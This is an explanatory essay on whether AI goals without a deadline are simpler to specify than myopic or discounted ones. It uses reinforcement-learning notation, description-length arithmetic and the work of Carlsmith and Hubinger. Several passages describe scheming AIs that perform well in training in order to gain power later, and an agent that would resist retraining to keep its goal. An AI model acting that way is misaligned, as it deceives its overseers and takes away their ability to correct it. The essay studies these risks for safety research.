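# Whether long-term or short-term goals are simpler to specify

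## Goals over time and what makes one simpler than another

Goals differ in how far into the future they extend, as well as in what they are about. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to collect stamps, rewarding it at the end of each day for that day's haul, and the system becomes good at it. Its goal may be to collect as many stamps as possible by 11:59 tonight, or to collect as many as possible with no end date. Both goals lead to much the same behavior on an ordinary training day, so the developer can learn little from the reward about which one the system has. Some writers on AI safety argue that the goal with no end date is more likely, because a deadline is one more thing to specify and training tends to produce goals that take less specifying.

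Whether long-term goals are simpler to specify matters because how far ahead an AI's goal extends affects what the AI has reason to do. A stamp collector that stops caring at midnight gains nothing from a warehouse that opens next spring, and loses nothing if its developers retrain it tomorrow. If its goal has no deadline and it doesn't discount later stamps, it has a reason to acquire money and storage space, and to prevent any retraining that would make it want coins instead. *Scheming AIs*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), asks whether an AI might perform well in training only in order to gain power later. Such an AI would need, among other things, a goal that outlasts the training episode (roughly, the stretch of activity that the training signal covers). Carlsmith's basic case for expecting such a goal is that goals do not come with time limits by default, and making a system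 indifferent to everything after some date takes extra work. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care about the solution when the five minutes are up.

Carlsmith also gives the main reason to doubt this, which is that training never directly pushes a model towards such a goal and penalizes the goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward. For example, a model given five minutes to work on a problem will score badly if it spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem sometime this century.

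The stamp argument assumes that goals with shorter descriptions are more likely to arise in training, and that goals without a time limit have shorter descriptions. Either assumption could be false even if the other is true. The second is harder to check than it looks, because it depends on which goals one compares and how one measures length.

### Four ways to count the future

The usual notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Time is divided into steps, and r(t) is the reward at step t, where t = 1 is the present. An objective is a rule for ranking possible courses of events. The four objectives discussed here differ only in how they add up the rewards.

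| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Next reward only | r(1) |
| Sum up to a horizon H | r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H) |
| Discounted sum | r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + …, with γ at least 0 and below 1 |
| Undiscounted sum without end | r(1) + r(2) + r(3) + … |

When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected value of the sum. The horizon H is the number of steps that count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ. Setting H to 1 or γ to 0 gives the next reward alone, and letting H grow without bound or setting γ to 1 gives the endless sum. People call an objective myopic if it ignores everything after some short limit, though the term does not specify the limit. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* describes agents that care only about the next action as having a "time discount rate of zero", meaning γ = 0. Economists use a zero discount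 rate to mean the opposite, that later benefits count in full.

The same post contains a toy problem that distinguishes the four objectives. An agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing brings a reward of +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. If each episode counts as one step, an agent that counts only the next reward presses. For an agent with a horizon of two or more steps, or one that adds up all future rewards without end, pressing totals −9, so it refrains. For the discounting agent, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, so it presses only if γ is below 0.1. The post also warns against inferring an agent's goal from the reward scheme, because training that rewards only short-term results might produce an agent that thinks only about short-term results, but does not guarantee one.

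Less extreme settings of H and γ can matter just as much. In their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore drew a small environment with three possible first actions. One leads quickly to a steady 2 points per step, another leads after a longer wait to 10 per step, and the last leads after a slightly longer wait still to 11 per step. With a horizon of five steps, the totals are 6, 0 and 0, so the first action is best. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly best. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward picks the third. Lowering γ to 0.2 makes the first action best again, even though the environment is the same.

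Kaelbling and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of horizon. One is a fixed deadline, such as "until 11:59 pm today". The agent has fewer steps left each time it acts, so its best action in the same situation may change as time runs out. The other is a receding horizon, where the agent always looks H steps ahead, however long it has been running. "Over the next 24 hours" becomes a receding horizon if it is reapplied every hour, and a stamp collector with that goal will still be collecting next year.

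Discounting gives every future reward some weight, but in practice it has a soft horizon. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is commonly called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Some weight lies beyond this horizon: with γ = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the total comes after the tenth step. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, prefers to measure the horizon as the delay beyond which only half the weight remains, which is about 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 69 for γ = 0.99. He calls this the effective horizon and 1/(1−γ) the quasi-horizon. He argues that, by either measure, discounting only appears to have no horizon, and that for any given horizon some task needs a longer one. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. If one step is a day, a stamp collector with γ = 0.99 gives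 a stamp a year from now about 2.5 per cent of the weight of a stamp today, so it has no deadline but cares little about stamps in the distant future.

Textbooks don't usually give an agent the endless undiscounted sum, the goal that is supposed to be the simplest of the four. Kaelbling and colleagues list the standard objectives as the finite horizon, the discounted sum and the long-run average, and they note that the discount can be regarded as a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum bounded. Thirty years later, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the infinite-horizon discounted problem and the finite-horizon problem as arguably the two most studied.

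### Measuring length in bits

The English phrases "stamps indefinitely" and "stamps up until 11:59 pm today" differ in length, but English is a poor ruler. The usual replacement comes from algorithmic information theory. Fix a programming language, or more abstractly a universal Turing machine U, which is the mathematician's model of a general-purpose computer. The description length of an object s, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is then the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U produce s:

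K_U(s) = min { length of p : U(p) = s }

For a goal, the object being described is a ranking rule, so the program must take in a course of events and return a score. The theory also has a conditional version of complexity, which *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, defines as the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another as input. This is the version to use for goals because any agent capable of planning already has a world model, the part of it that predicts what will happen. A stamp collector's world model, for example, will include stamps and very likely clocks. Carlsmith makes the same point about concepts such as honesty and reward, saying that the complexity that matters is what a goal adds once the agent understands the world.

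No general procedure can compute these lengths. Compressing a string gives an upper bound on its complexity, as *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) explains, but someone may still find a shorter program. Claims about which goal has the shortest program therefore rest on comparing the shortest programs found so far.

A simplicity prior converts description lengths into probabilities by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit. A goal with a description of L bits gets a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so if one goal is d bits shorter than another, the odds in its favour are 2^d to 1. A ten-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and a twenty-bit difference gives about a million to 1. Twenty bits is less than three typed characters at eight bits each. Because such small differences in length change the odds so much, people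 argue over whether stating a deadline lengthens a goal's description at all.

Odds like these are less decisive than they seem. In a related argument, Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2^100 worrying goals for every harmless one. If each training update could halve the number of candidate goals, a hundred updates favouring the harmless goal would cancel the whole disadvantage, and large training runs contain far more updates than that. The same arithmetic applies to a twenty-bit gap, so even a modest amount of evidence from training can outweigh it.

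The prior is an assumption about how training works. Ray Solomonoff proposed the ideal version in 1964 as a universal method of prediction, but Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* why it cannot be fully universal. No computable predictor can eventually learn every computable pattern, because one can always construct a computable sequence that defeats it. More generally, every learning method must start from restrictive assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. A preference for short programs is one such assumption. It may describe neural network training well, but that needs evidence.

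There remains the choice of language. The invariance theorem limits how much it can matter. For any two suitable universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object s,

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the reason with LISP and Python. Anyone can run a short Python program in LISP by putting a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of it. The interpreter's length is the same for every program, so LISP never needs more than that many extra bits. According to the notes, this constant is irrelevant for long enough strings.

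Two goals that differ only by a deadline have descriptions of nearly the same length. Switching languages can shift each length by up to c, so it can shift the small gap between them by up to 2c. The invariance theorem therefore allows a 20-bit advantage in one language to become a 20-bit disadvantage in another. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to force such a reversal by changing an ordinary language so that one very short input triggers a chosen long program. In a language changed this way, "stamps until 11:59 pm today" could have the shortest description of any goal.

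That language is unnatural, and Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, expected reasonable languages to agree much better. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), he supposed that their estimates would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That is close enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*, but not to settle a difference of twenty bits. The theorem only limits how much languages can disagree, and ordinary languages may well rank two very similar goals the same way. Carlsmith has the impression that different measures of complexity often agree, though he does not rely on it.

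LISP and Python are not the relevant languages for judging simplicity in a trained network. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the choice of language as part of the learner's inductive bias, its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others. Carlsmith suggests measuring simplicity by how many of the network's parameters an algorithm takes to encode. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other purposes. He finds this the most convincing reason to think that training selects for simplicity at all.

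### What the word "simple" describes

So far, "simple" has described the text of a goal, which is the shortest program for its ranking rule given what the agent already knows. In arguments about training, the word often has to describe something larger.

One option is to measure the simplicity of the whole agent, which includes a world model and a procedure for choosing actions as well as a goal. Training shapes all three at once. Carlsmith discusses a toy analysis by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that adds up the complexity of the three parts and assumes that only the goal differs between the agents being compared. On that assumption, the agent with the simplest goal is the simplest agent. Carlsmith is not sure the assumption holds. An agent that plays along in training for the sake of a distant goal has to work out when playing along serves that goal and when to stop. That reasoning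 may take up extra parameters, even if the goal itself is simple to specify.

The other candidate is the agent's behaviour, as described by its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions. A short goal does not guarantee a short policy. The object of chess fits in a sentence, but nobody has found a sentence that says how to play perfectly. An elaborate goal can also have a short policy, if the same action serves the goal best in every situation the agent meets.

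The distinction matters because some of the best-known evidence that neural networks are biased towards simplicity concerns their behaviour. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that the map from a network's parameters to the input-output function they produce favours simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small already acts as a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. Neither paper separates a network's goal from the rest of the network. To conclude from this work that a stamp collector will probably want stamps for ever, one must also show that the goal with the shorter description produces a simpler agent or simpler behaviour. The four objectives may rank differently depending on whether one compares the text of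 the goal, the agent or what the agent does.

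## How much description a deadline or a discount adds

The argument that training favours goals without a deadline has four premises:

1. "Stamps without end" and "stamps until 11:59 pm today" share a core, which is the rule for counting stamps.
2. The goal without end is the core alone, and the other goal is the core plus a limit.
3. Describing the limit takes extra bits.
4. Each extra bit halves the probability that training produces the goal.

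If all four hold, an AI trained to collect stamps is more likely to want them indefinitely than only until midnight. Carlsmith gives a similar example with gold coins. A developer trains a model to get coins in one episode after another, and before the model understands that it is in training, it learns the goal "get gold coins over all time". The model may earn as much reward with that goal as with "get gold coins on the episode", because it doesn't yet know that other episodes exist, or because it has few chances to give up coins now for coins later. Carlsmith expects a time limit to take extra work, but that is not quite the same as taking extra bits, because a goal could be short to state and still hard to train into a network.

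The second premise does not hold for every goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose goal is to answer a user honestly, regardless of what the answer causes. This goal excludes later events without mentioning a date or duration. The premise fits goals about stamps and coins better, because these can keep accumulating after midnight, and the goal has to specify that later ones don't count.

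Supporters of the argument sometimes compare dropping a deadline with learning a general rule. An AI trained to follow instructions could learn a separate rule for each kind of request, such as "write a poem when asked for a poem" and "answer a question when asked a question", or it could learn "be obedient". The general rule is shorter, and the difference grows with every new kind of request. Dropping a deadline saves only one clause, however long the AI is trained, so the strength of the argument depends on how much description that clause adds.

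### The price of a single deadline

The calculations below are illustrative, not published estimates. They need a way of writing whole numbers in bits that lets a computer reading a long string tell where each number stops, which ordinary binary doesn't do.

The Elias gamma code, which Peter Elias published in 1975, solves this with a run of zeros. To write a number H, find the largest power of two that is no bigger than H, and call it 2^N. Write N zeros, then write H in binary, which takes N + 1 digits. The reader counts the zeros and knows how many digits will follow. The number 5, for example, becomes 00101. The length is

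2⌊log2 H⌋ + 1 bits,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The number 1 takes one bit. The number 1,000 takes 19, nine of them zeros and the other ten its binary form, 1111101000.

A deadline also needs some words around the number, such as "stop after". Suppose these words take 5 bits, enough to pick one instruction from a list of 32. The core takes the same number of bits with or without a deadline, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

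| Limit in steps | Bits for the number | Bits including "stop after" | Odds in favour of no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 64 to 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 12 | 4,096 to 1 |
| 100 | 13 | 18 | 262,144 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 24 | about 16.8 million to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 39 | 44 | about 17.6 trillion to 1 |
| Any finite limit | | | 32 to 1 |

The last row is the one that matters, and it gives the argument much weaker support than the argument would have if the only alternative to stamps forever were stamps for exactly 1,000 steps. In that case, the argument would look overwhelming.

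### One limit against all of them

The last row comes from adding up the weights of all the finite limits. In the gamma code, the number 1 has a weight of 1/2, the numbers 2 and 3 have 1/8 each, and the numbers 4 to 7 have 1/32 each. Each group has twice as many numbers as the one before, each with a quarter of the weight, so the groups contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Including the words "stop after" multiplies this sum by 2^(−5), or 1/32, so an unlimited goal is 32 times as likely as all the goals with finite limits combined.

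Someone worried about an AI seeking power cares much more about whether its goal has a time limit than whether that limit is exactly 1,000 steps. Most of the 16.8 million comes from picking 1,000 from all the possible numbers. It is just as unlikely that a stranger was born at 3.42 am on 6 May 1983, but that is no reason to doubt that she was born. Carlsmith warns of a related confusion in arguments about scheming. Training may easily reach some goal in a large set, even if no single goal in the set is especially simple.

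A more compact code for numbers doesn't change this result. Elias also devised a delta code, which writes 1,000 in 16 bits instead of 19. This lowers the odds against a limit of exactly 1,000 steps to about 2.1 million to 1. But the weights of all the numbers still add up to 1, so the odds against any finite limit stay at 32 to 1. No code that lets the reader tell where each number ends can raise the total above 1. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the 5 bits for "stop after".

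Those 5 bits depend on the language. Suppose every goal has a slot for its horizon that can't be empty. The shortest codeword in the gamma code, a single 1, could mean "no limit", and the other codewords could mean limits of one step, two steps and so on. The unlimited goal then gets half the weight and the finite limits share the other half, so the odds are even. In a language where "stamps" means stamps now and adding "for ever" takes 5 more bits, the odds are 32 to 1 against the unlimited goal. The case for next-action goals depends on a language of this kind.

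Even in the original language, leaving out the deadline takes some bits, because the description has to mark where it ends. The 5 bits are the difference between marking the end of the goal and marking that a deadline follows. A language may also have several ways to limit a goal in time, such as a number of steps, a calendar date, an event or a discount. If each of these four takes 5 extra bits to introduce, each is 1/32 as probable as no limit, and the odds in favour of no limit drop to 8 to 1.

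Mathematicians have shown how much an awkward choice of language can damage an agent's beliefs, though their results don't cover its goals. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, gives more credence to environments with shorter programs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) considers a version of AIXI that cares only about its first m steps, and constructs a language in which every policy is optimal for it. Every program in this language begins with a string of m bits that scrambles the agent's first m actions. All scrambling strings are equally likely, so no action looks better than any other until those m steps are over. The result fails if the agent cares about more steps and the language stays the same.

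*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar construction to agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. A badly chosen language gives them a pessimistic and unshakeable belief about their own future behaviour, so they never learn to act as an agent with an infinite horizon would. Nobody expects a neural network to use a language this contrived, but a result that depends on 5 bits is much easier to overturn than the results these constructions overturn. Nobody has measured how many bits "stop after" adds to a goal's description in the language a neural network uses.

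### Long limits with short names

Unlike a true measure of description length, the gamma code always uses more bits for large numbers than for small ones. It gives limits of 1,023 steps or fewer about 99.9% of the total weight of all finite limits. A reader might conclude that an AI with a time-limited goal will almost certainly have a short-term one.

If description length means the length of the shortest program, a huge number can have a short description, because a program can calculate the number instead of spelling it out. Take a limit of 10^100 steps, which at one step per second is far longer than the age of the universe, about 4 × 10^17 seconds. The gamma code uses 665 bits for 10^100. But a program can also give the numbers 10 and 100, at 7 and 13 bits, with an instruction to raise the first to the power of the second. If that instruction takes 5 bits, the total is 25. Adding "stop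 after" makes it 30 bits, only 6 more than for the limit of 1,000 steps, so the goal with the 10^100-step limit is only 64 times less likely than the goal with the 1,000-step limit.

Most numbers of that size have no such shortcut. A typical hundred-digit number has no pattern, so a program can do little better than list its digits, which takes over 300 bits. The exceptions are round numbers and others with a simple formula. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which describes AIXI, suggests one of these exceptions when it discusses how far ahead the agent should look. It proposes a very large lifetime with low complexity, such as 2^(2^16) steps, a number with nearly 20,000 decimal digits. The paper leaves open whether the exact choice of horizon hardly matters at that length or will turn out to be a central problem.

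A stamp collector with a limit of 10^100 seconds has the same reasons to gather money and resist retraining as one with no limit. The odds of 32 to 1 compare unlimited goals with all limited ones, including some that are just as far-sighted in practice. Comparing goals that end with the training episode with goals that outlast it would group the goals differently, and the result would depend on the length of the episode and on whether its boundary has a short description in the agent's own terms.

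### What a discount costs

A discount limits a goal gradually, and its description length varies greatly with its form. A constant discount factor γ requires only one number, which can be stated as 1/(1−γ). When γ is 0.99, this number is 100, which takes 13 bits in the gamma code. If "discount by" takes 5 bits, as "stop after" does, the total is 18 bits, the same as for a deadline at 100 steps. A less tidy value, such as γ = 0.98731, takes more digits to state. As before, if we consider the whole class, allowing any γ, the odds against a constant discount depend only on the bits needed for "discount by".

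Stating one number may add little description, but someone still has to choose the number. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a general measure of machine intelligence, argues that discounting by a constant γ only turns the problem of weighing near rewards against distant ones into the problem of choosing a parameter. The paper's more promising candidate gives the reward at step k a weight of 1/k², which has no parameter to set.

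Hutter also recommends a quadratic discount, one version of which gives step k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)). The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, and those from step 2k onwards add up to half that, so an agent at step k puts half of its remaining weight on roughly the next k steps. At step 30 it looks about 30 steps ahead, and at step 3,000 about 3,000. Hutter compares this with people, who seldom plan for more years than they have already lived. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested discounts of this family on simulated agents, and the growing horizon affected when an agent chose to collect distant rewards.

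A quadratic discount has no parameter to specify, so it adds only the length of its formula to the goal's description. It shows that a goal can include a discount without having a time scale. The agent must keep track of its own age, though, which an agent with a constant γ does not need to do.

Hutter's universal discount goes further. The weight of the reward at step k is

2^(−K(k)),

where K(k) is the description length of the number k. Steps whose numbers have short descriptions get more weight. A stamp collector with this discount, counting in days, would care more about day 1,000,000 than about most of the days shortly before it, just because a million is a round number. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that the weight is at most 1/k for most values of k, and never falls below a constant divided by k·(log k)².

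What makes this discount so far-sighted is that a program for k is most of the way to a program for any number that one can calculate from k. To produce 10^k, for instance, take the program for k and add a short routine that raises 10 to that power. The routine has a fixed length of c bits whatever k is, so

K(10^k) ≤ K(k) + c.

Step 10^k therefore has at least 2^(−c) times the weight of step k, no matter how large k is. The same holds for any other computable function in place of 10^k, with a different constant, so the agent's effective horizon grows faster than any computable function of its age. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, this is the longest horizon that keeps the reward sum finite and lets a program approximate that sum from below.

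The universal discount shows that a goal can discount the future and have a very short definition, yet still give weight to the extremely distant future. But a short definition isn't always a short program. Description lengths are uncomputable, so no program can calculate the discount's weights exactly. An agent could only approximate the weights, and its goal would then include the approximation method.

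A discount with no pattern is at the other extreme. If an agent gives each future step its own weight, and each weight takes 10 bits, a thousand steps take 10,000 bits. If the steps never end and no rule connects their weights, the discount has no finite description. Most conceivable discount functions are like this, but nearly all the ones that economists and computer scientists use have a formula with one parameter or none, partly because of an argument about consistency.

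### Stationarity and the single number

The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, asked what follows from a few simple postulates about how someone ranks plans that stretch into an infinite future. He showed that they imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, at least for broad classes of plans. The most important postulate for the present question is stationarity. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) states it like this. Let x = (x1, x2, …) and x′ = (x1′, x2′, …) be two streams of outcomes, and put the same outcome z in front of both. Then

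x is at least as good as x′ if and only if (z, x1, x2, …) is at least as good as (z, x1′, x2′, …).

In other words, pushing both streams back by one step and giving them the same beginning does not change which is better.

To see why this leads to a constant discount, suppose the agent ranks streams by a weighted sum, d1·u(x1) + d2·u(x2) + …, where u gives the value of an outcome and d1, d2, … are the weights. Putting z in front moves every outcome to the next weight, so x1 now has weight d2, x2 has weight d3, and so on. The ranking stays the same for every pair of streams only if the shifted weights are proportional to the originals. Each weight must therefore be the same multiple, γ, of the one before it, so the single number γ replaces an infinite list of weights.

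The full theorems need more postulates than this. *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) proves that stationarity and several other axioms hold exactly when the agent discounts by a constant factor. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019) notes that Koopmans never said exactly which streams his preferences covered, and that later authors corrected and extended his paper. The conclusion is fairly robust to weakening stationarity. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) allows limited departures from stationarity, for agents whose weights fall steadily towards zero, and still derives an exactly constant discount factor γ.

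Deadlines violate stationarity, because adding the same outcome to the start of two streams can change which one is preferred. For example, a collector that counts only the stamps from the first 1,000 steps prefers a stream with an extra stamp at step 1,000 to an otherwise identical stream. If the same outcome is added to the start of both, the extra stamp moves to step 1,001, where it no longer counts, and the collector becomes indifferent. A goal that covers only the next reward violates stationarity in the same way, but an undiscounted sum satisfies it as long as the totals are finite.

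This may be part of why a deadline feels like an addition to a goal, since it singles out one moment in an otherwise uniform timeline. But a uniform ranking isn't always shorter to describe. A deadline at step 1,000 breaks the uniformity and adds only 24 bits, while an elaborate value of γ preserves it and may take hundreds. Koopmans was also describing orderly preferences, and what a network learns in training may be less orderly.

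Stationarity concerns the ranking an agent makes at one moment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study an agent that makes a new ranking at every step. Its weights can change as it ages, so the weight it gives at time k to a reward at time t can be any number from 0 to 1. Describing such an agent may take an infinite table of weights, with a row for each k and a column for each t. Lattimore and Hutter call the agent time-consistent if, in every environment, it never changes its plans merely because time has passed.

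Their main theorem shows that an agent is time-consistent if and only if its weights at every later time are proportional to its initial weights. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change any ranking, so one list is enough to describe the agent. If the weights also depend only on the delay between now and the reward, the same argument about shifted lists applies, and γ must be constant. The economist Robert Strotz had shown this last point in the 1950s.

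| What the weights must satisfy | What remains to specify |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A number for every pair of decision time and reward time |
| Plans never change as time passes | A number for every reward time |
| Weights depend only on the delay | A number for every length of delay |
| Both | One number, γ |

A consistent goal isn't necessarily short, since the list in the second row can be as irregular as one likes. A short goal can also be inconsistent, as hyperbolic discounting shows. It gives a reward delayed by n steps the weight 1/(1 + κn), and specifying the single number κ takes about as much description as specifying a constant γ. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. With κ = 1 per day, the distant sums are worth 3.44 and 3.23, so the agent waits for the larger one. Thirty days later they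 are worth 55 and 100, and it takes the smaller one. With a constant γ, the agent always compares 110γ with 100, so its choice is the same at any distance. *Being serious about non-commitment* gives this as the fundamental reason why constant discounting avoids reversals. In the simulations with AIXI-like agents, hyperbolic discounting led an agent to procrastinate.

A receding horizon, which moves forward as the agent does, can have worse results. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment where the agent can either stop and collect a reward or carry on, and the reward for stopping rises at each step, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that always looks two steps ahead calculates that stopping one step later gives a larger reward than stopping now, so it waits. It makes the same calculation at every step, so it never stops and collects nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps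 and takes the reward of 3/4.

A goal with a fixed deadline is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because the agent applies the same list of weights throughout its life. But "stop at step 1,000" takes just one number to specify, and so does the inconsistent goal "always look 1,000 steps ahead." If training selected only for short descriptions, it would therefore do little to favor the consistent goal over the inconsistent one.

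The simplest list of weights to describe is all ones, which means no discounting. Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant because it removes the need for a table. They can use it only by restricting the environments to ones where the expected rewards still to come shrink towards zero. That restriction is an assumption about the world, and stating it adds back some of the description saved in the goal.

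### Whether a few bits could decide anything

By these figures, a deadline adds between 5 and 24 bits to a goal's description, depending on whether one counts the whole class of limits or a single one. Carlsmith's estimates of how much simplicity could matter give a sense of how large that is. He compares the goals of scheming AIs with those of AIs that want what their developers intended, rather than the same goal with and without a deadline, but his method works for both comparisons.

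He first estimates how much capacity an AI could save if its goal made no use of the concept of honesty. He assumes a network with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. He also assumes that the network uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, so the saving is at most a millionth of the network's capacity.

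Even that is far too high, because a capable AI has to understand honesty anyway. To illustrate how little it might take to turn a known concept into a goal, Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but once someone has learned both concepts, pursuing one doesn't obviously take more machinery than pursuing the other. The goal might only have to point to the right concept. If the network had 2^50 concepts, about a thousand trillion, 50 bits would be enough to label each one. At one parameter per bit, a simpler pointer could save at most 50 parameters over an average one, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith offers this as an aid to intuition and expects the details to be tricky.

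At the same rate, "stop after 1,000 steps" would take 24 parameters out of a trillion, and "stop after" alone would take five. Whether such numbers are negligible depends on why training favours simplicity. If training draws goals at random, with probabilities that halve for each extra bit, then 24 extra bits make a goal 16.8 million times less likely, whatever the size of the network. If training favours simplicity because unused parameters can do other useful work, then the simpler goal's advantage is the extra reward gained from 24 spare parameters, which must be close to zero in a network of a trillion.

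Carlsmith, who favours the explanation from spare parameters, does not take for granted that training picks models in proportion to their simplicity. Some theory does point towards the halving rule. A result called the Levin bound concerns the probability p(f) that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes a function f. As Carlsmith summarises it,

p(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + O(1)),

where O(1) is a constant that does not depend on f. The bound puts a ceiling on the probability of complicated functions, but it doesn't guarantee that a function 5 bits simpler is any more likely. If the constant is larger than a couple of dozen bits, it could hide the whole price of a deadline. Carlsmith suspects that the result may be nearly empty, though he notes that a researcher who has worked on it disagrees. He gives more weight to experiments in which simpler functions did turn out to be more probable.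 Those experiments measured simplicity by how well a function's outputs compress, which is too rough a measure to pick up a difference of 5 bits.

There is also less reason to expect a preference for simplicity in goals than in beliefs. One explanation for the success of neural networks is that patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a learner that leans towards simple answers is more often right. Carlsmith points out that this explanation applies less readily to goals, because there is usually no true goal for a simple guess to match.

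Carlsmith points out an awkward consequence of the view that training selects very strongly for simple goals. If the simplest long-term goal for an AI with a detailed knowledge of physics is to maximise hydrogen, then on this view training should produce an AI that wants hydrogen, even if the training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of predictions like this. Overall, he thinks scheming AIs probably can have simpler goals than other AIs, other things being equal, but that the difference may be quite small.

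The missing deadline could still matter when two goals earn the same reward. An AI that wants hydrogen will usually collect few coins, so training soon weeds it out, unless it already understands training well enough to collect coins anyway. But an AI that wants coins for ever and one that wants them only today may earn exactly the same reward, and then even a small preference for simplicity could decide between them. Their rewards stop being equal once the AI that wants coins for ever gives up some of today's coins to have more tomorrow.

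## Whether caring only about the next action is the simplest goal of all

Every comparison so far has treated a goal with no time limit as the starting point and a time limit as an addition. The opposite view starts from the present action. An agent always acts now, whatever it wants, so a goal that concerns only its present action needs no date, duration or clock. On this view, caring only about the next action is the simplest goal, and any longer horizon, including an endless one, adds to the specification.

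Two formulas show what such a goal leaves out. Write s for the agent's situation and a for an action it could take. An agent with a long-term goal picks the action with the highest expected value of

r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + …, given s, a and the agent's own later choices.

An agent with a next-action goal picks the action with the highest value of

M(s, a),

where M is any rule that scores an action in a situation. The second formula has no sum, no horizon and no discount. It also needs no assumption about what the agent will do later. The first does, because the stamps that today's order brings in next month depend on whether the agent remembers to pay for them next week.

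Specifying "now" takes no extra code here, because the program must already store each candidate action while scoring it, and M reads the action from that place. A deadline refers to things the program may not have stored, such as a clock reading and a date to compare it with. In a language that works this way, the earlier odds of 32 to 1 favour the next-action goal over the unlimited one.

That figure assumes that M is equally short in both cases, which is often false. The assumption works well for Carlsmith's example of a model whose only goal is to answer honestly, because honesty is a property of the reply, so M can be evaluated immediately. Making this model far-sighted would require an addition, such as a goal of producing as many honest replies as possible over all time. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the short-sighted goal is simpler.

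Collecting stamps is different because hardly any action puts a stamp in the album at the moment the agent takes it. An agent that cared only about immediate additions to the album would never order stamps. To collect them, it needs an M that scores an action by the stamps it will lead to, which makes the goal depend on future outcomes again.

The next-action goal also looks simpler because the notation already has a symbol for the agent's action. Suppose instead that the goal has to refer to the agent's world model, which describes the whole course of events. "The number of stamps that ever exist" is then a count over everything in the model, and it may need no separate instruction to add up over time. A next-action goal has to pick out what this agent does next from all other events, which requires specifying which part of the world is the agent and which events are its actions.

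### An optimizer that stops at its own action

Evan Hubinger has defended next-action goals as a natural goal for an AI, though he accepts that they have this drawback. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), he outlines a plan for building safe AI with roughly today's machine learning methods. The plan starts by describing a simple, natural class of agents that could do everything people want from an advanced AI without ever having a reason to deceive anyone. His best guess is the class of agents that care only about their next action. By "natural" he means, roughly, not too complex under a simplicity prior.

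An agent that cares only about its next action could still think about the distant future. Hubinger's example is an agent whose goal is to take the action that HCH would take. HCH is an idealised arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. It would take far too much computation to run directly. An agent imitating HCH would have to work out a great deal about long-term consequences, since HCH would consider them, but only to get its current action right.

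The agent needs a Cartesian boundary, a line between itself and the world that separates its actions from their consequences. Hubinger calls a boundary robust if the agent keeps essentially the same idea of its actions and observations whatever true facts it learns. For example, an AI that answers questions in text might discover that its words pass through a server, which stores them in a log that its developers read. If it came to see the log as its action, it would have a reason to protect the log, and its goal about the next action would have become a goal about the world.

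Hubinger thinks that a robust boundary should take fairly little extra description, because a powerful agent needs a world model that describes things at several levels anyway. He would be quite surprised if the boundary added enough to make the whole class unnatural, though he gives no figure in bits. This fits the conditional measure of description length, which counts only the bits needed to point to a concept the agent already has. But the boundary must also stay in place as the agent learns, and a pointer that works today may not guarantee that.

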